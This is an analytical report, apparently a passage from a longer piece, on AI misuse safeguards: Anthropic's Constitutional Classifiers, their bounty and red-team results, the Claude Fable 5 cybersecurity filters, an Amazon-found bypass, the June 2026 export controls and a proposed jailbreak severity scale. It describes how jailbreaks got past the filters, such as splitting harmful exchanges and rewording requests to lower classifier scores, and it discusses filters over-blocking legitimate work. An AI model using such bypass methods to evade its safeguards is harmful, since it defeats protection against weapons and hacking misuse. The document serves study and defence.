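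The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation covers, among other things, whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before deploying Grok features with a critical impact on those risks, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission had not announced an outcome by 3 December.

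This duty is especially relevant because the fault would have been easy to find before launch. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Her article is an opinion piece based on a forthcoming study, and the Commission has not yet decided whether X had to include Grok.

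Other governments acted faster but less thoroughly. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January. Malaysia blocked it a day later but lifted the block after X announced the new restrictions. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent such images. California's attorney general ordered the company on 16 January to stop generating non-consensual explicit imagery, and his office later said its investigation was "still very much underway". Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Britain's data protection regulator also opened an inquiry.

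The EU has since banned AI tools that digitally undress people. The ban took effect on 2 December and carries fines of up to €35 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Vergnolle questions whether adding new rules is better than vigorously enforcing those that already applied to X.

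## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

A filter against weapons misuse has to work against people who expect a refusal and keep trying, whereas Grok's users got sexualised edits just by asking. Anthropic's filters of this kind, called Constitutional Classifiers, target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company has published two generations of the design, along with the results of attempts to break them.

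Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced the first generation of classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, because someone without scientific training would need reliable answers throughout a long project and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

### From written rules to training examples

A classifier's constitution lists in ordinary language what the classifier should block and what it should allow. The published example for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or weaponising the chemicals most tightly controlled under the Chemical Weapons Convention, or with evading those controls. The much longer list of allowed subjects includes the chemistry of soap, fireworks and photosynthesis, and requests that only sound like forbidden ones, such as scaling up farm production. It also includes serious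 crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, which Claude's refusal training is supposed to handle. This leaves the classifier one narrow subject to learn.

Anthropic then uses language models to turn the constitution into training data. A model without refusal training writes requests on each listed subject, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. Anthropic translates and rephrases the examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise a subject in many forms. Contractors supply separate, ordinary harmless conversations.

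Examples from the allowed list improved the classifiers' ability to catch attacks by more than 40%. They helped because Anthropic has to set the threshold so that refusals of harmless requests stay below a fixed limit. If a classifier gives high scores to questions about soap, Anthropic has to raise the threshold to allow them, which also lets through some dangerous requests.

A Constitutional Classifier needs new examples and retraining when its policy changes, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies an edited policy immediately. However, a small trained model can replace a large one. In the 2025 tests, classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from instructions and 32 examples. Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution if a classifier blocks too much. It did this for Claude Fable 5's biology filter, and blocks fell by about 85%, according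 to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

### Stopping an answer partway

The first generation used one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the answer as Claude wrote it. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. For example, an answer about industrial chemicals might score 0.02 after its first sentence, 0.1 after its second, and 0.8 as it begins to describe how to make a restricted chemical. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would stop the answer there, and the user would be left with the two harmless sentences.

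Training such a classifier is awkward because each example has only one label, for the whole answer. Sharma and colleagues train it to predict that label from every possible starting portion of the text:

loss = *λ* × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over all positions of (error in predicting the label from the text so far).

The first term keeps the classifier close to its original task of modelling language, and *λ* sets how much that counts. The second term rewards the classifier for recognising harmful answers early. But a system that has stopped an answer can't change its mind when the next sentence looks innocent, so in use only the highest score so far matters. The researchers therefore adjust the prediction during training. If *s*ₜ is the score at position *t*, the prediction there is

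*p*ₜ = (1 − *ω*)*s*ₜ + *ω* × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ).

At the start *ω* is 0, so the classifier learns from every position, which keeps training stable. Three-quarters of the way through, *ω* reaches 1, and the prediction then matches how the system will use the scores.

Stopping an answer partway helps only if the harmful part hasn't yet reached the user. The researchers cut off each blocked answer where the classifier would have stopped it and had a language model check the text before that point. In 117 of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the user would already have received harmful information. During testing, a software error also let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic traced one tester's apparent universal jailbreak to this error, which was unrelated to the classifier's accuracy.

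### The first tests

Anthropic tested several versions of the first generation, so no single system earned all of the results.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the earliest system, a prototype, through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if a grading model judged that it had at least half the relevant detail found in answers from a model without safeguards. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six at the half-detail standard, and none contained answers to more than five in full detail.

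This prototype was far too strict to release, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Its resistance to attack is therefore weak evidence about the resistance of a filter that customers would tolerate.

On a random sample of the testers' prompts, a model without safeguards gave a harmful answer 16% of the time. The rate was this low partly because many testers had reworded the questions so much that even a full answer contained little of the forbidden detail. Refusal training reduced the rate to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the harmful answers that the input classifier had missed.

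For the next version, Anthropic expanded the list of allowed subjects, used a smaller model and covered only chemical weapons. It generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tested them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. In its announcement of the method, Anthropic described this increase as not statistically significant. Computing cost rose by 23.7%, mostly from reading input, since the average exchange contained about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output.

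The filter would have affected chemists more than most people. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In ordinary chats about chemistry, it blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so the errors were partly due to using a model too small to handle advanced chemistry.

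In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least the first question together spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Four participants got through all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

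Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four participants needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. The answers they obtained also tended to be less detailed than an unguarded model's. Averaged over the eight questions, passing answers scored about 70% as high as the unguarded model's, though on one question they scored slightly higher. Participants had little reason to seek more detail, because they could move on as soon as an answer passed.

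The public test was easier than a real attack in some respects. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon might have to test the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have patched them. On the other hand, if one person spends the 50 hours and publishes the method, others can use it without repeating the work.

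### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with Constitutional Classifiers switched on. The company's policy requires stronger protection for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could give such help but could not rule it out. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Their constitution had a third category for uses that might be acceptable but were close to the threat, between the forbidden and the clearly harmless.

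Before the release, Anthropic took 25 dangerous biology questions and disguised them in known ways to make 10,000 test prompts. The new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had drawn detailed answers in earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the older system. Anthropic already knew about all of these attacks, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would block new ones.

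Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to respond quickly. It would learn of them from its offline monitoring, from firms that watch public forums and black markets, and from a reward programme paying up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. A language model would then write many variations of the reported attack, and Anthropic would retrain the classifier on them. To test this, the company divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing into an older and a newer half. Training on variations of the older attacks cut the success rate of the newer ones from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the rate of false alarms on graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour and checking it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

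With this plan in place, Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days, or up to 73 days a year. That risk is acceptable only if a weapon maker needs steady help. Anthropic assumes that non-experts would ask dozens of questions over weeks or months as problems arise, so they would repeatedly lose access to a working jailbreak. Someone who could get a complete weapon plan in an afternoon would need only one of those days. After consulting outside experts, Anthropic considers this less likely but acknowledges that it isn't sure.

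Anthropic said when it announced the Opus 4 protections that they were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to keep users from learning single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

None of these measures can protect traffic that bypasses the classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, reports that the classifiers did not run on these 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. Testing the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed this gap in coverage.

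### One classifier for the whole exchange

Further testing showed that an attack could succeed if the request and the answer each looked harmless separately, because the input classifier judged the request without the answer and the output classifier judged the answer without the request. Such attacks often made Claude less capable. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that preserve even more of the model's ability.

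In January 2026 Anthropic published a second generation, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which replaces the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. This classifier checks the request first, then rechecks the whole exchange as the answer grows. It needed no new kind of training because the existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges.

Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the old design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old design because it used a larger model to check the answers.

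### What two-stage filtering costs

Besides reducing false alarms, two-stage filtering saves money, which is why Cunningham and colleagues adopted it. A cheap classifier checks everything and escalates anything suspicious to an expensive one, and only the expensive one can refuse. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of checking one exchange at each stage and *e* is the share that the first stage escalates, then

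average cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In Anthropic's first two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Setting *c*₂ to 1 gives an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of this, or 77%, which matches the share reported in the paper. The researchers had also switched to a newer second-stage classifier that used about a third as much compute as the original exchange classifier. Together, these changes reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to that original. The simple formula would predict a factor of nearly seven, so it leaves out some of the compute the system actually used.

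A first stage that escalates 10% of traffic would block too many exchanges if it were the only filter. In a two-stage system, a false alarm at the first stage uses only a little extra computing, and the user never notices it. A miss is more serious because the exchange never reaches the second stage. If the first stage escalated 98% of dangerous exchanges and the second caught 95% of those, the system would catch about 93%. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

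Under the formula, the system's compute would still be 0.33 even if the first stage escalated nothing, so further reductions required a first stage that used less compute.

### Adding a probe

An activation classifier, or probe, can be that stage because it needs less computation. The new system uses a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A standard function then converts the total into a probability. By the paper's estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion calculations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

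Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The first averages its raw scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word can't stop an answer. The second deals with answers that become harmful only near the end. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, and only one goes on to dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared paragraph, because half of the examples containing it have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position's error according to

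weight at position *t* ∝ exp(*z*ₜ ÷ *τ*),

where *z*ₜ is the averaged raw score and *τ* controls how sharply the training concentrates on high scores. Positions that look harmless have low scores and hardly count, so the probe can treat the safety paragraph as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer has a high score, and the training penalises it heavily.

The probe let through around 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attacks, almost as few as a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It was more likely than the classifier to flag harmless scientific requests.

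Averaging the scores of the probe and the text classifier worked better than using either alone. In Karne's experiment, a single monitor did better than the best pair, but that pair raised an alarm whenever either monitor did. Averaging can also raise an alarm when both scores are only moderately high. The errors of the probe and the text classifier were also less correlated than those of two text classifiers, probably because the probe draws on different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems at the same false alarm rate, so the improvement did not come from blocking more.

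In the final system, the probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the text classifier's score (45%). Since the first stage uses almost no compute, the compute formula gives 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055. That is about eight times less than 0.43, as the paper reports, and more than 40 times less than the original exchange classifier. Anthropic's summary of the second generation gives the added compute as roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

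### Results of the second generation

| System | Running cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

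The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. The final system is also practical for users, since it refused one in 2,000 exchanges during a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025. It escalated about 110 exchanges for each one it refused.

Anthropic describes that refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation, but the comparison depends on the earlier figure of 0.38%, which came from about 19 extra refusals in a small sample. The final system's rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table's first row, which is for a later version of the first-generation design. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

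The improvement in robustness is less certain because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final system were as easy to break as the first design, testers would still find at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts about 15% of the time. This calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but testers build on their earlier tries. Anthropic also changed the test between rounds, replacing four of the eight questions and raising the top reward to $35,000. Higher rewards should make a system look weaker, which strengthens the evidence that the final system is more robust, but the new questions could have made it look weaker or stronger.

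### What the success criterion leaves out

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, no attack got the final system to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, got it to answer at least six. An attack that got full answers to five of the eight would not count as serious.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, made this objection to the first bounty. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The answer depends on what a person can do with partial help, and Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of that. A weapon project has *N* steps, and every one must succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. They suppose that an attacker as good as their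 best tester gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half on the rest. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and

chance of finishing = 0.77ᴺ with the filter, 0.95ᴺ without it.

The filter reduces the chance of finishing a 50-step project from about 8% to 0.0002%, but it reduces the chance of finishing a 10-step project only from 60% to 7%. The calculation also assumes that one failed step ends the project. Someone who noticed the failure could ask again or look up the missing detail elsewhere, losing only time. Partial jailbreaks therefore matter most when the project is short or its failures are easy to spot, and a test that counts only universal jailbreaks is least informative about those cases.

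A real attacker could also use a different jailbreak for each question. The 2025 paper accounted for this by combining each tester's best answers across all their reports, and the best tester reached full detail on six of ten questions. The 2026 paper does not give this total. In the 2025 bounty, more than 30 reports met the half-detail standard on the easiest question, but only four did on the hardest. If the questions a weapon maker needs answered are among the easy ones, the filter is weaker than its average suggests.

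The half-detail standard is relative, so it does not set a fixed limit on dangerous information. Half the detail a much stronger model can provide about a weapon could be enough to help, even if half of what a weak model can provide may be useless. The grading model also checks for expected phrases and facts but can't test whether the instructions would work. Sharma and colleagues found that the grading model did not reliably distinguish general scientific knowledge from information someone could act on, which can make a jailbreak look more or less dangerous than it is.

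The 1,736 hours of testing amount to less than one year of full-time work for one person. That is a serious test of what a lone amateur might manage, but a well-funded group could spend far more time. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two text classifiers, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

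## Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters and the export controls of June 2026

Anthropic also uses classifiers against hacking. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, had stricter cybersecurity filters than any earlier Anthropic model. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on the model because researchers at Amazon had found a way past the new filters, and Anthropic took it offline worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter. Much of the dispute was about how serious the bypass was, which the industry had no agreed way to measure.

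### The design at launch

In April 2026, Anthropic released a model of similar ability, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders of important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Fable 5 was the first model it released on those terms. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, only the safeguards prevent the public from using Mythos 5's hacking skills.

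Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests go to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

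Fallback makes false alarms less harmful, because a web developer whose harmless question sets off the filter still gets a competent answer. An attacker gets help too, but only from a model that was already on sale, so the arrangement is as safe as Opus 4.8 with its own safeguards. The notice shows attackers which requests the filter catches, but without it honest users wouldn't know which model had written their code.

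In early data, fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused only 0.05% of exchanges, but the two rates are not directly comparable because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's filters cover far more subjects.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and traffic through other companies' platforms. It says it uses the data only for safety, logs all human access to it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. The stored traffic helps Anthropic find attacks spread over many requests.

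Since June, Fable 5 has also assessed its own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking the model whether the conversation involves harm, what kind, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that, at a 1% false alarm rate, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. A 1% false alarm rate would be too high for blocking, but it is more manageable when flagged conversations are queued for review. The method also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

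### The launch tests

Before the release, Anthropic ran Fable 5 on hacking tests, such as getting its own code to run inside the Firefox browser, with the filters set to block instead of falling back. The model made no progress. With fallback switched on, according to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scores far higher than both on skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). These tests used undisguised requests, so they show only that the filters recognise obvious hacking.

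Other tests involved deliberate attacks.

| Attacker | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a reward programme | More than 1,000 hours of attempts | No universal jailbreak |
| Outside testing organisations | Long tasks that the model carries out as an agent | No universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one |
| An unnamed outside partner | Single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | Fable 5 complied with none |
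| Anthropic's automated attacker | Short, simple hacking tasks over 400 turns, with restarts after a block | More resistant than Anthropic's earlier public models |

A thousand hours of testing without a universal jailbreak sets only a loose limit on how hard one is to find. If testers found them at random, at an average rate of one every 333 hours, they would still find none in 1,000 hours about 5% of the time (*e*⁻³). The true average could therefore be a few hundred hours, which a small criminal group could manage. Some testers also achieve more per hour than others. The institute made its progress in what Anthropic calls "a brief initial testing window", so the 1,000 hours provide little evidence of what such a team could do with more time.

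### Four classes of request

After the model's return, Anthropic published the rules its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to follow. They divide requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water plant | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit; testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
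| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging; installing security updates; analysing logs | Allow |

The prohibited class includes some tasks that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an attack can evade antivirus software. Anthropic blocks them anyway because they help attackers far more than they help defenders. Whether high-risk work is a crime depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. The tester from the first section, who was hired to break into a web server, makes high-risk requests and therefore needs Mythos 5.

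Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, since defenders need to repair them, but not those that only top experts could identify. A request to "check this code for security holes" could lead to either kind. A classifier given only the request has to predict how hard the flaw will be to find, and one that is also given the answer still has to estimate whether other models could have found it. The correct label can also change when another company releases a better model.

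### The safety margin

Anthropic handles this uncertainty by blocking some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin was much larger for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, and truly dangerous requests score 0.7 or more. A filter with no margin blocks at 0.7, while one with a wide margin blocks at 0.3. An attacker then finds a wording that lowers every score by 0.2. A dangerous request that falls from 0.8 to 0.6 gets past the first filter, but the second still blocks it. A probably harmless request that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 gets past both. The attacker has jailbroken the wide-margin filter, but has gained only an answer that Anthropic would have liked to allow.

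This is why Anthropic calls the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June minor. The margin doesn't stop a wording that lowers a request's score by more than the margin's width, and it also catches every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.7.

### From the Amazon report to the return

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud platform, tested Fable 5 and found a way to prompt it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

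Accounts differ on what Amazon did next. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised broader concerns with US officials. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that Amazon engineers gave their report to the Commerce Department on 12 June, hours before the models went offline. The order matters because security researchers usually give a developer time to repair a flaw before telling others about it.

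The export controls of 12 June barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the talks had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

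Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic had said it would release such a model only with strong safeguards, and within three days someone had bypassed them. Officials had no standard for telling a minor bypass from a dangerous one, and they could reverse a suspension more easily than a successful cyberattack.

But nationality was a poor basis for the controls. A criminal with a US passport could have used the same bypass, while the order affected Anthropic's own foreign-born staff. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who called the government's reaction "way out of line" with the contents of the Amazon report, which Anthropic had shown her. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) describes an open letter in which about 100 security leaders argued that the ban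 disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its model GLM-5.2.

Politics may also have influenced the decision. ITPro notes that the Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that senior officials had clashed with the company's leaders over regulation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. This history makes it harder to read the decision as purely technical, though it doesn't show that the security concern was a pretext.

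To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic's earlier work on biology filters suggests that retraining can also protect against related attacks, but the 99% figure covers only the reported technique, and the company gave no figure for others.

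The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports. If Anthropic is right that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, the fix inconvenienced programmers while doing almost nothing to hinder attackers.

According to Anthropic's summary, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong, even though the earlier filter had prompted the controls. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

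### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. All eight models it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

This argument is strong for the specific outputs in the report. If Haiku 4.5 writes the same exploit, the jailbreak gives attackers almost no extra capability, and a foreign attacker cut off from Fable 5 could use Kimi instead.

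The argument is weaker as a defence of the filter. The researchers' findings show only what the technique produced, and a harder target might have revealed a flaw that no other model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it didn't publish the prompts or the range of targets it tried. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) relays Anthropic's statement that an unnamed security firm tested Mythos 5.2, a November successor, and that one in six of the confirmed bugs the model found had escaped every other frontier model the firm tried. At that rate, a sample of a few vulnerabilities could easily include no such bugs.

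The phrase "could identify" also covers models of very different reliability. If 1,000 programs had one flaw each, a weak model that finds a given flaw on 5% of attempts would find about 50 in a single pass, while a strong model that finds it on 80% would find about 800. Both could identify every flaw, but the weak model would need about 31 passes to match the strong model's single pass, even if its attempts were independent. Anthropic did not say how many attempts the other models needed, or whether they also reported many false flaws that an expert would have to weed out.

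Measuring a filter's adequacy against what is already available also makes the standard depend partly on how strict other companies choose to be, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 have safeguards of their own. If every developer permits whatever its rivals permit, no single model adds much risk, but together they make a good deal of hacking help available.

The opposite policy has drawbacks too. If Fable 5 refused to find flaws that free tools can find, attackers would use those tools and defenders would lose a good assistant. Anthropic's comparison is a sound reason not to panic over the Amazon report, but it helps much less in judging whether the filter would hold on tasks where Fable 5 is better than everything else, which are the only tasks where the filter is really needed.

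### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do as much | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences |
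| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, and ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak can therefore be hard to use but valuable to an expert hacker, or the reverse.

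The raters add the four scores and convert the total into a level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). They can then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the factor were five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one. Adding scores on such a scale amounts to multiplying the underlying harms:

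*k*^(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) = *k*ᵃ × *k*ᵇ × *k*ᶜ × *k*ᵈ,

where *a* to *d* are the four scores and *k* is the increase in harm for each point. A score of zero then multiplies the harm by one, which leaves it unchanged. That makes sense for a secret jailbreak, which can still do damage in the hands of whoever has it. It makes no sense for one that gives attackers nothing, so the draft has a special rule: if capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 and the other axes don't count.

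Anthropic's Log4Shell example depends on this rule. In December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell would have scored high on capability gain. If it worked on no other flaw, its breadth score would have been zero, but the raters could still have raised the level because a single unknown flaw in such widely used software is serious enough to justify it. Every scanner now finds Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero on capability gain and be rated zero overall, even if it were public and worked on the first try.

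By the same rule, the Amazon technique would rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's account of it is complete. Anthropic, whose product was suspended for 19 days, has therefore helped write a scale that would probably rate the cause of the suspension at zero. Amazon also helped draft the scale, which offsets this conflict of interest a little. A bigger problem is that someone has to judge what a jailbreak could do beyond the known examples, and the developer usually has both the best access and the strongest interest in a low score. The draft also sets no level at which a government should intervene, which was the question in June.

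Anthropic called the scale an early draft, asked for criticism, and opened a programme for researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. In September, Anthropic's system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That phrase matches the scale's top level and leaves open whether testers found less severe jailbreaks.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

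Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic kept a wide safety margin, but it also reduced false alarms, which developers had complained about. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The filters still triggered more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, and in early testing its cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60%, Pogorelec reports. For a user who got both reductions, 100 blocks would have become 40 and then 16. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which is possible because a more accurate classifier can allow more harmless requests without allowing more dangerous ones. But the drop in blocks could also come from a narrower safety margin.

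Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released stronger Opus models, but they are probably too capable for this role. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. Sending blocked requests to an unguarded Opus 5.5 would therefore provide most of the help the filter is meant to block.

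Access for professionals has widened. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. Business customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs but has no open-ended chat in which users could ask for an attack.

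Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, dated 8 December, announces filters that block even verified users from researching new ways to break widely used cryptography. The filters apply to Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on Opus. Some legitimate mathematics, such as number theory, may set them off. A new attack on standard encryption would be at the opposite end of the severity scale from Log4Shell today, because no scanner could find it and replacing the encryption could take years.

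## Claude Fable 5's biology filter and the cost of blocking legitimate work

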